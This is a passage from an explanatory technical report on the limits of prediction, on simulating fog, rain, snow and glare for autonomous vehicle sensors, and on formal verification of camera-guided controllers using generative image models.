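An outdoor machine's behaviour also depends on the weather, and errors in weather forecasts grow too. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied equations with no randomness whose solutions stay within limits but never settle into a repeating pattern. He showed that such solutions are generally unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly can develop into very different ones. His example was three equations for the circulation of a heated fluid. Because measurements of the atmosphere always contain some error, Lorenz concluded that acceptable forecasts of its exact state in the distant future may be impossible.

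More accurate measurements can always extend the forecast in the 1963 model. Lorenz proposed a stricter limit in 1969, which Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains with a simple calculation. Errors in a single cloud grow faster than errors in a storm, and errors in the small eddies inside the cloud grow faster still. Suppose that a forecast is good for 7 days, and that errors grow twice as fast each time we halve the size of the smallest features in the model. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on:

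$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

Even a weather model with infinitely fine resolution could predict only 14 days ahead. In Lorenz's 1969 calculations, individual cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. Nobody can therefore forecast whether a cloud will cover the sun over a particular field at a particular minute tomorrow, although that may change what a camera records.

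Researchers disagree about how far ahead weather can be predicted. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and suggested that errors in large weather patterns, rather than in the smallest eddies, may often limit regional forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted the starting conditions for past dates until an AI weather model reproduced the weather that followed with some skill for at least 33 days. The same starting conditions helped a second model less, so part of the gain probably came from offsetting the first model's errors. A forecaster would also have to find these starting conditions without knowing the later weather.

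The best AI weather models do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Pangu-Weather in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Forecasts from the version that advances 24 hours per step were skilful for 9.3 days, while those from the version that advances one hour per step were skilful for only 2.0 days. Tiny differences in the starting state grew slowly in the 24-hour version and quickly in the one-hour version. The researchers argue that daily data leave out fast, small motions, so the network learns the average effect of these motions without their rapid error growth.

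*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) argues that AI weather models need better physical constraints, but the Pangu-Weather results suggest that more realistic error growth can make forecasts less accurate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not settle whether the missing error growth also distorts forecasts of extreme events and probabilities.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a path

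Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 such forecasts, plus one with unaltered starting conditions, up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. The weather is predictable if the forecasts stay close together and unpredictable if they spread apart. The share of forecasts with rain gives a probability of rain. ECMWF's *Fact sheet ensemble forecasting* (2020) calls such probabilities reliable if, for example, an event happens in 70% of the cases where the forecast gave it a 70% chance.

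We can sometimes predict the distribution of outcomes even when we can't predict any single path. Take a dial whose angle from the top doubles at every step, ignoring full turns, so that $L = 2$. If we know the starting angle to within a millionth of a turn, the uncertainty covers the whole dial after 20 steps. But if every angle within that millionth was equally likely at the start, almost every direction is equally likely at the end, so we can predict with confidence that the pointer will finish in the upper right quarter in about 25% of runs. Lorenz similarly observed that the statistics of turbulence often behave regularly even though its details do not.

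The same applies to the crop-row vehicle. Suppose its heading estimate has a new random error for each image, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Its distance from the centre line will then settle into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres, according to the vehicle's equations. We cannot predict which side of the line a particular vehicle will be on after a minute, but very few will be more than 6 centimetres from it.

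This approach fails if every run shares the same mistake. The Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* states that an ensemble samples the uncertainty assuming the model is perfect. If the 2-degree error is actually constant rather than random, the real vehicles drift into the stems while the simulated ones stay within a few centimetres of the line. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that errors in a predicted distribution also depend on the one-step error and $L$.

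Simulations can also miss rare outcomes. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 runs will contain it. Even a correct distribution may be too broad to help with a decision. The dial's 25% is the same for every starting angle, so it doesn't help predict a particular run. Similarly, a weather forecast for a date several months away can do little better than the usual range for the season.

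### Ways to limit the growth, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and restart them from new observations. The controller that uses SkyJEPA predicts 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead, then carries out only the first command and starts again from a new estimate of the drone's state. In outdoor flights, the drone was an average of 0.24 metres off a circular path, compared with 0.39 metres for the network that predicts the state directly. The difference is much smaller than in the long rollouts because frequent restarts also limit how far a poor model's errors can grow.

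Restarting requires observations, which do not exist for a journey that has not happened yet. Engineers can instead start short rollouts from recorded states, but these may not include the states a new controller would reach after several minutes. Computing time is also a constraint. Rao and colleagues found that comparing 512 command sequences over 20 steps took about 10 milliseconds on the drone's computer, which was all the time available.

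An ensemble requires one full model run per member and does not make any member more accurate. AI models reduce the computation needed. ECMWF's AI ensemble also has 50 members, but ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* notes that the model needs little enough computation to allow much larger ensembles.

Another option is to train the network on whole rollouts, which penalises errors that grow. Each of SkyJEPA's training examples required 20 successive predictions instead of one. This does not guarantee accuracy beyond the length of the training rollouts, and SkyJEPA's compounding ratio kept rising up to step 60.

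A model can also avoid repeated steps by predicting the state at the horizon directly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) shows that this gives a better bound whenever the direct prediction's error is smaller than the accumulated bound for a rollout. With the numbers in the first table, a direct prediction 100 steps ahead needs an error below about 1,400 if $L$ is 1.1, but below 0.1 if $L$ is 0.9, so the advantage is greatest for unstable systems. However, the relationship between the first state and the hundredth can be much harder to learn than a single step, and the prediction leaves out the states in between. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that generates the whole sequence of states at once and had smaller compounding errors than one-step models.

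## How do rain, fog, snow and light change a system's behaviour, and how are they simulated?

Weather changes what a vehicle's sensors record. It also changes how the vehicle moves, because tyres grip less on a wet or icy road. In the update equation, the camera function $s(x_t, e)$ already depends on the conditions $e$. To account for changes in grip, the motion function must depend on $e$ too, so $f(x_t, u)$ becomes $f(x_t, u, e)$.

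Most weather simulation covers only the effects on sensors, and its accuracy varies with the type of weather. In one large comparison, vision models' results on simulated snow predicted well which models performed best in real snow, but results on simulated fog were a poor predictor of performance in real fog.

### Fog

Many self-driving cars carry a *lidar*, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and works out distances from the time each reflection takes to return. Fog weakens the pulses because its droplets scatter the light. After a distance $R$, the share of light that remains is $e^{-\alpha R}$, where the attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists define *visibility* $V$ as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so

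$$e^{-\alpha V} = 0.05, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 20}{V} \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

With a visibility of 50 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.06 per metre. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the clear-weather reflection from an object at distance $R$ by $e^{-2\alpha R}$. This factor is $e^{-4.8}$, or about 0.8%, at 40 metres and about 9% at 20 metres.

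The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor, an effect called *backscatter*. If the fog's reflection is stronger than the object's, a lidar that reports only the strongest reflection records a false point in the fog, closer to the car than the object is. In one real scene, Hahner and colleagues found these false points on the open side of the road but not on the side with a hill. A car could brake unnecessarily because of a false point ahead, or too late because an object's reflection is missing.

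Light from an object to a camera crosses the fog only once, but the fog also adds light of its own. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard formula for the brightness $I$ of a pixel:

$$I = J e^{-\alpha d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\alpha d})$$

Here $J$ is the pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $d$ is the distance to the object. At 40 metres in the same fog, the pixel is a mixture of 9% object and 91% fog. If a car and the road beside it differ by 50 brightness levels in clear air, they differ by fewer than 5 in the fog.

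### Rain, glare and wet roads

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on rain. Falling drops weaken lidar reflections, add false points to the lidar data and make camera images less clear. Radar is generally affected less, although raindrops also scatter and weaken its waves.

Drops that stick to a lens may be worse than drops in the air. A falling drop affects one or two images, while a drop on the lens can distort the same part of the image for many seconds. The resulting error could persist, like the crop-row vehicle's steady 2-degree error, instead of averaging out.

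Low sun can also last for a whole stretch of road. It causes glare and lens flare in camera images. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *S2R-Bench* that it affects lidar too, because sunlight enters the detector together with the laser reflections.

Wet roads and fog change how lights look at night. *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) treats a wet surface as darker and smoother than a dry one. A smoother surface reflects light more like a mirror, so headlights can produce bright streaks on the road that move with the cars. In fog, street lamps gain halos. A simulator that only darkens a daytime image would miss both effects.

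### Snow and the seasons

Snow can hide lane markings, kerbs and other things a machine steers by. It can also cover other cars and freeze onto the sensors.

Aircraft and spacecraft have a similar problem if they find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. This method is called *visual terrain-relative navigation*, and NASA's Perseverance rover used it to land on Mars. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that researchers at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tried to match images of summer foliage with images of the same terrain after the leaves had fallen. With a standard matching technique, 50% of the attempts ended in navigation failures.

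The researchers then trained a neural network to remove seasonal differences from the images before matching them. This raised the share of correct matches to 92%, and the system could identify the other 8% as unreliable in advance, so the vehicle can switch to another way of navigating. The researchers tested only a change of season and left fog, rain and falling snow for later work.

### Longer stopping distances

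Even a car with perfect sensors needs more room to stop on a slippery road. The strongest possible braking is about $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. From a speed $v$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this gives about 29 metres if $\mu$ is 0.7, which is typical of dry asphalt, and about 102 metres if $\mu$ is 0.2, which is typical of packed snow. Each second of delay before the brakes act adds another 20 metres.

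Now suppose fog prevents the car from detecting a stopped vehicle until it is 40 metres away. On the dry road, the car can still stop if it reacts within about half a second. On the snow, it would hit the vehicle at about 56 km/h even if it braked instantly. To stop in time, it would have to be travelling at about 45 km/h or less. A test of the sensors alone would not reveal this difference, because the detection distance would be the same on both roads.

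### Adding weather to recorded data

One way to simulate bad weather is to start with recordings from a clear day and change them according to physical formulas. Hahner and colleagues do this for lidar, one point at a time:

1. They multiply the strength of the recorded reflection by $e^{-2\alpha R}$.
2. They calculate how strongly the fog would reflect the pulse at every 10 centimetres between the sensor and the object.
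3. If the fog's strongest reflection exceeds the object's weakened one, they move the point closer to the sensor. Otherwise, they leave it in place and make it dimmer.

The camera formula requires a distance for every pixel. Ordinary cameras do not record distance, so Mohamed and Huang estimate it with a neural network. They rejected a method with half the typical error at short range because it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 metres away, which would have left distant parts of the image too clear.

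This approach keeps the real street, traffic and sensor quirks, and it lets engineers set the visibility in metres. Both simulations assume uniform fog, although real fog is often patchy. The scenes also show clear-day traffic, with more people and vehicles than are usually on the streets in dense fog. Because the recording is fixed, the car cannot brake earlier or take another path, so the method tests perception but not the closed loop.

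The formulas do not suit every sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, has camera and lidar data for visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres in fog. It leaves the radar data unchanged because simulated radar fog would have added an artefact instead of reproducing a real failure.

### Rendering weather in a driving simulator

Driving simulators based on game engines build the whole scene from 3D models, so if the simulated car brakes, the next image shows what it would see from its new position. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) added lidar fog to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. As the fog thickened, the lidar's range and object detection accuracy fell. At an open junction, the false points formed a semicircle, much like the one Hahner and colleagues saw in real fog.

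The weather settings in a simulator may have no clear physical meaning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) set cloud, precipitation and fog to 0%, 33% or 67%. Unless somebody measures how "33% fog" affects contrast, nobody can say what visibility it represents or how often such fog occurs on a real road.

Engineers at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that simulators also differ from reality in their materials, reflections and sensor behaviour. They judged a simulator's realism by what it was used to test. A simulator may be realistic enough for testing how a car plans its path but not for testing whether it recognises a pedestrian.

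Newer simulations include some of the missing physics. *Fog-FWL* (2026) adds patchy fog to CARLA scenes and traces light that scatters several times before it returns to the lidar, although it allows only one bounce off a solid surface. It provides 12,000 separate frames, each from a different viewpoint. Developers can use them to train or test a detector, but the frames do not form a continuous drive in which a car reacts to the fog.

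### Learned translation and relighting

Researchers can train a neural network on images of clear and bad weather to convert one into the other, without writing down the physics. In the first part of the doctoral thesis *Data synthesis for downstream tasks in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Muşat uses such networks to change the weather and lighting in real street images, and combines several to produce mixtures of weather. Training on these images improved detection in real bad weather, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points.

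These networks can reproduce details that nobody has a formula for, but they are harder to control. Mohamed and Huang left them out of a comparison because such networks generally do not let the user set the visibility. Muşat also notes that the first method does not change the structure of a scene, so it won't add a broken-down lorry to a street, for example. Video models that add weather from a text prompt are also hard to control, because a phrase such as "heavy snow" does not specify a snowfall rate.

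Liu and colleagues combine explicit physics with learned models. *AutoWeather4D* works on ordinary driving video in four stages:

1. Neural networks estimate the distance, orientation, colour and roughness of the surface at each pixel.
2. The program changes those surfaces. Snow collects where they face upwards, and puddles make the road darker and smoother.
3. It recalculates the lighting, with headlights and street lamps as separate spotlights in three dimensions.
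4. A video-generating network adds realistic fine detail.

Because the lamps are separate from the rest of the scene, a user can switch one on and see its reflection on the wet road. The main steps take about five minutes for a foggy clip. Some earlier methods had to fit a new 3D model to each clip, which took up to an hour. Twelve people compared the videos with those from four other systems and chose *AutoWeather4D*'s in 83% of its comparisons.

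The benefit for perception was much smaller. Extra training on the altered videos raised a network's average accuracy on real adverse-weather images from 60.7% to 62.5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not reproduce complex effects such as spray from passing vehicles and has difficulty hiding the background in heavy fog without losing its structure. The method also edits only video, so an engineer testing a car with lidar would have to simulate the lidar separately and keep it consistent with the video.

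### Artificial rain on a test track

Some test sites spray water on real cars, which avoids modelling drops on a lens. But the amount of rain can differ from the setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the CARISSMA test site, where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced an average of 31.2. At the PAVIN site, a setting of 175 produced about 139.

Artificial rain may match the intensity of real rain but differ in the size and spread of its drops. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a lidar detected fewer points on its target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different arrangement of nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops.

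Xia and colleagues measured artificial rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area and compared its drop sizes and speeds with about 10,000 samples of real rain. The two paths they recommend for testing scored 0.43 and 0.46 for realism, where 1 is a perfect match. They therefore propose that testers report the rain along the car's path, with an uncertainty, instead of the rain machine's setting.

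### How simulated and real weather compare

Wang and colleagues trained object detectors on clear-weather recordings from Beijing and tested them on both real and simulated bad weather. The table shows *average precision* for cars, a score out of 100 that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms:

| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
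| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Camera, strong light | 22.4 | 15.5–31.5 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |

The camera figures exclude one of the four simulation tools because the detector scored 38.8 in every condition with it, which suggests that the tool did not alter the images. With the other three tools, the camera detector scored about three to four times as high in simulated fog as in real fog. A developer who relied on these simulations would have been far too confident in the detector's performance in fog.

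The lidar result is the opposite, but it is weak evidence about snow. The simulated score is 33.2 for both snow and strong light, so it is probably the score on unaltered data. If so, the detector did better in real snow than in clear weather, which makes sense only if the snowy scenes were easier for other reasons. The simulated and real sets show different scenes, which affects the camera results too.

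Comparing many models on the same two sets of images reduces this problem, because every model faces the same difference in scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, 2025) did this for networks that label every pixel of a street image. They calculated the correlation between the models' scores in simulated and real conditions, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

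Models' average performance across all 15 types of simulated damage correlated at 0.76 with their performance in real bad weather. Simulation can therefore help a developer choose between models. The correlation does not make simulation suitable for estimating a failure probability, because it could be just as high even if every model did much worse in real snow than in simulated snow.

Images that look realistic to people are not necessarily better for training a detector. In Mohamed and Huang's study, 22 people compared pairs of foggy images and preferred the new method's fog to that of an older dataset in 93% of 440 judgements. But detectors trained on the new fog scored only 5.9 and 6.3 out of 100 on real fog, slightly below the 6.5 of a detector trained only on clear images. A detector trained on roughly 800 real foggy images scored 25.5. Training first on simulated fog and then on those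 real images raised the score to 27.9 at best, using a version of the older fog with improved distance estimates. The new fog's best score was 27.2, and the difference was within the variation between training runs.

The earlier lidar study had more encouraging results. Hahner and colleagues tested five detectors on real recordings, and the best scored 77 for cars in clear weather, 70 in light fog and 46 in dense fog. Adding simulated fog to the training data raised the five detectors' scores in dense fog by 1.0 to 4.6 points. Part of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because training cannot restore light that never returns to the sensor.

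The two studies differ in their data as well as their sensors. Hahner and colleagues trained and tested on recordings from the same dataset, made with the same lidar. Mohamed and Huang trained on one company's images and tested on another group's images from a different region, so unfamiliar streets and cameras may partly explain the low scores. To isolate the effect of fog, researchers would need to record the same route with the same sensors in clear air and in fog, then add simulated fog to the clear recording.

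### Waymo's preparation for winter

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) is the robotaxi company's own account of how it prepared for snow. By October 2025, its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. According to the company, the software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road, and a car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip.

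Waymo tests its cars on real winter roads, makes them lose traction on ice at closed courses, and simulates rare events such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which it describes as a once-in-100-years event. Unlike most of the research above, this testing covers both the sensors and the cars' motion. However, Waymo's account includes no test results, so outsiders cannot judge from it how closely the simulated snow matched real snow or how often the cars misjudged the road surface.

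## What can be proved about a camera-guided system when its camera is replaced by a model?

Engineers can prove that a camera-guided machine is safe for whole regions of starting states if they replace the camera with a neural network that generates images. The proof covers every image the network can generate, which no number of simulated runs could do. It applies to the real machine only if those images include what the real camera would record.

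### Replacing the camera with a network

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and applied it to a light aircraft that steers along a runway at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance $d$ from the centre line and its heading $\theta$. The controller uses these estimates, $\hat d$ and $\hat\theta$, to set the steering angle to $\phi = -0.74\hat d - 0.44\hat\theta$, with angles in degrees.

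The estimating network takes a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) to produce such images. A GAN has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is generated or comes from the training set. Training adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies.

The generator $G$ takes the aircraft's state and two extra numbers called *latents*, written $\ell$ here. The latents account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. With $G$ in place of the camera function, the update equation becomes

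$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; g(h(G(x_t, \ell_t)))\big)$$

Every function in this equation now has a known formula. The generator and the estimating network form one network that takes four inputs (two state variables and two latents) instead of 128 pixel values. The proof has to cover every image that $G$ produces when both latents are between −0.8 and 0.8, rather than every possible image of the runway, which nobody can define. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latents between −1 and 1, but narrowed the range for the proof because the outermost values often produced images with artefacts.

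### Computing every state the aircraft could reach

The proof works with the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the aircraft could be in at a given time, for any permitted starting state and any permitted latents. Katz and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. They divide the range of each state variable into 128 equal intervals. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
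2. For each cell, a verification program finds limits on the steering angle, $\phi_{\min}$ and $\phi_{\max}$, that hold for all states in the cell and all permitted latents.
3. They put the extreme values into the motion equations. The upper limits on the next state are

$$d_{\max} + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_{\max} + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_{\max}$$

   where $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels. The lower limits use the minimum values in the same way. Together, the limits form a rectangle that contains every possible next state.
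4. They mark every cell that overlaps the rectangle as reachable.
5. They repeat the calculation from the marked cells.

The marked cells always include every state the aircraft could reach, and some it could not. If no marked cell is unsafe, the system is safe. If any marked cell is unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft might never get there.

Katz and colleagues started with every position up to 10 metres from the centre line and every heading up to 10 degrees from straight ahead. The marked region shrank towards the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. From then on, marked cells led only to other marked cells, so the aircraft can never leave the region. A simulated run could not prove this, because it covers only a limited time.

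### Checking the generator

To check how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues search for the closest match to each one. For an image $p_i$ from state $x_i$, they compute

$$\min_{\ell}\; \lVert G(x_i, \ell) - p_i \rVert$$

The *recall* of the generator is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance, where a distance of 1 means changing one pixel from white to black. Recall was correctly low for one generator that mostly left out the centre-line dashes.

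High recall is still limited evidence. The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so recall cannot be used to detect conditions missing from them. Two images that differ little in their pixels may also lead to different steering commands.

### Why the bounds loosen

Rounding up to whole cells adds a little to the reachable set at every step. This can become a serious problem, as in the emergency-braking system in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its state is its distance from that vehicle (up to 60 metres) and its speed (up to 30 metres per second). A 100 by 100 grid divides these ranges into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The controller updates the braking 20 times a second.

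A car in the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, and according to the model's equations it stops within about 3 centimetres even without braking. But that movement can take it into the next cell, so the calculation marks that whole cell as reachable and starts the next step from its far edge. The marked region therefore advances 0.6 metres per step and reaches the stopped vehicle after 100 steps, or five seconds. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe with this method.

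The rectangle in step 3 adds further looseness because it combines extremes that cannot occur together. The aircraft steers right more strongly the further left it is, but the calculation pairs the leftmost position in a cell with the weakest correction found anywhere in that cell.

More frequent steering normally improves control, but it also adds more rounding per second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could prove 90% of the taxiing grid safe when the controller acted once a second, 76% at ten times a second and none of it at 100 times a second. For a controller that acts continuously, they reached 84% by approximating the controller with a simple linear formula in each cell. However, existing tools could not confirm the formulas' error limits in about 80% of the cells, so the 84% is not fully proved.

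### Getting tighter bounds

The most direct remedy is *refinement*, which splits an inconclusive cell into smaller ones and analyses each separately. Smaller cells usually have tighter bounds because the images and commands vary less within them. However, the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Splitting each side of a cell into six gives 36 pieces for a system with two state variables and 1,296 for a system with four.

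*Symbolic analysis* avoids rounding after every step by treating several steps as one calculation. Cai and colleagues copy the generator, controller and motion equations for each step and join the copies into one large network. The verification program then bounds the final state directly in terms of the starting state. For the aircraft, the region near the centre line contained 661 cells with the original method and 240 when they analysed two steps together. But the computing time rose from about 51 hours for single steps to almost 4,000 for two.

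*Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe states and works out which cells could lead to them. Let $F(c)$ be 1 if the aircraft might leave the runway from cell $c$, and 0 if it cannot. All cells off the runway have $F = 1$. For every other cell,

$$F(c) = \max_{c'} F(c')$$

where $c'$ runs over the cells reachable from $c$ in one step. Katz and colleagues used this method to find the starting states from which the aircraft stays on the runway. Most of the inconclusive cells were near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

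An engineer can also combine forward and backward analysis by computing the forward set up to some intermediate time, then computing which states at that time could still lead to a collision. If the two sets do not overlap, no collision is possible within the horizon. Each calculation covers fewer steps, so less error builds up.

### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 of the 10,000 braking cells safe by joining three steps. Simulated runs from another 3,463 cells ended in a collision, which left 3,868 cells, or about 39%, unresolved. When they slowed the controller from 20 to 5 updates per second, they could prove more cells safe and only 3.5% remained unresolved, although simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

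*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that latents cause much of the looseness. A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so it is hard to know which range to allow, and a wide range greatly enlarges the reachable set. The paper's generator has no latents and produces exactly one image per state. Its training also penalises images that make the controller issue a different command than the original image would.

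The method was tested over 20 steps on simple simulated control tasks. One was CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The proofs covered 85% of the starting cells from which all sampled runs succeeded, compared with 76% for a GAN.

Geng and colleagues also extended these guarantees to the original camera images, using a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. They ran the system twice from each of many random starting states, once with original images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest gap between the two runs. With 99 pairs of runs, for example, the gap for a new pair has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded gap. They then widened the final reachable set by this bound.

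For CartPole, the amount was 0.093, or about 5 degrees for the pole's angle, and the requirement allows only 12. The share of successful cells that the guarantee covered fell from 85% to 13%. CartPole is unstable, so small differences between images can lead to large differences in motion. On another task, where a car must climb a hill, the share fell only from 96% to 94%. A revised version of the paper drops this step and lists it as future work.

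One image per state is enough for these tasks because the original images depend only on the state. On a road, images taken at the same distance look different at noon and at dusk, and a generator without latents leaves that variation out. Akinwande and colleagues therefore kept the latents but made them represent measurable conditions. They also combined forward, refinement, symbolic and backward analysis in one procedure, which first runs thousands of simulations per cell to find the unsafe cells.

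They applied the procedure to the grey-image version of the braking system, with the GAN that Cai and colleagues had released, and to a colour version with their own generator:

| Version, at 20 updates per second | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

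A cell is "resolved" when the researchers know whether it is safe. They resolved 100% of the cells in the grey version, but only 65% are safe. In the colour version, they resolved 82% of the cells and proved 47% safe. Nearly all of the remaining 18% had not yet been analysed, so the researchers don't know whether those cells are harder to prove or less safe.

Most of the unsafe cells reflect the limits of the brakes rather than mistakes in reading the images, so an unsafe cell is not necessarily evidence of a bad controller. The strongest braking in the model is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, the car would collide from about 32% of the states in the grid even under constant full braking. The procedure also counts a whole cell as unsafe if a single sampled run from it fails.

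Backward analysis proved 3,774 of the safe cells in the grey version and 4,216 in the colour version. Symbolic analysis, which Cai and colleagues had relied on, settled only three cells in the grey version and none in the colour version. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it settled so few. The grey version took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The colour version had run for 550 hours and was not finished, and they estimate that it will take about 3,600 hours in total.

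To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the system's distance-estimating network with a simpler type, because current methods bound the original type poorly. In a separate test with a budget of about 10 hours, they could prove 120 cells safe with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original type and size. That larger network had an average error of 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the simpler one. A designer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate system and one whose safety is easier to prove.

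### Does the proof apply to a real camera?

The main objection to all these results is that they are proved with an image generator in place of the real camera. If the generator never produces glare, the proof does not cover glare, however many cells it resolves.

Using physically meaningful latents partly addresses this objection. In the braking system's GAN, each of the four latents can vary between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can translate that range into weather or light. The colour generator's only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees above the horizon, so an engineer can see that the proof covers low sun but not rain, fog or a different kind of obstacle. The altitude may take any value at each step, so the proof covers a sun that stays low for the whole run. It also covers a sun that jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second, which makes the proof stricter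 than necessary.

From this, the engineer knows which conditions the proof is meant to cover, but not whether the generated images are accurate under them. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with images from the driving simulator CARLA, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The colour generator scored 0.82, and the GAN in the grey version scored 0.45. The only complete result is for the grey version, the less accurate of the two. Both comparisons used simulated images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so even a perfect score would not show that the generator matches a real camera.

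The objection therefore still applies to the real system. A proof with physical latents can support a claim such as "the car stops from these states at any sun altitude, provided the generator's images are accurate". Engineers have to test that accuracy separately, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee of it.

Some researchers are trying to measure whether a model still applies in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model the camera and its network with ranges of error probabilities instead of images. They record runs in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true error probabilities there fall within these ranges. This gives a two-part guarantee, for example 95% confidence that the model applies and, if it does, at least a 99% chance of a safe run.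 When conditions change, an engineer can lower the confidence instead of treating the old guarantee as either valid or invalid. However, the method needs recordings from the new environment, including the machine's true states, so it cannot assess a condition that nobody has recorded.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) avoids a learned generator and starts instead with a 3D scene made of coloured blobs called Gaussian splats, a format engineers also use to reconstruct real places. It calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as the camera moves or turns within a stated range, and it handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. The method could be used to prove results about a particular place, but bounding the camera's movement does not account for changes in the weather.

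### Using a simulator directly

Chakraborty and Bansal applied the grid method to a taxiing aircraft, taking images directly from X-Plane instead of from a generator. Their backward analysis needs only the steering command at each grid point, so the network can be of any type and use full-size colour images. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a separate run from every point would take about 67.5 days, because neighbouring runs repeat much of the same work.

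This approach provides no guarantee, because the steering command could differ between two grid points. A proof with a generator covers all the states in a cell and all permitted latents. Both approaches need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. For an indoor robot with five variables, Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 days.

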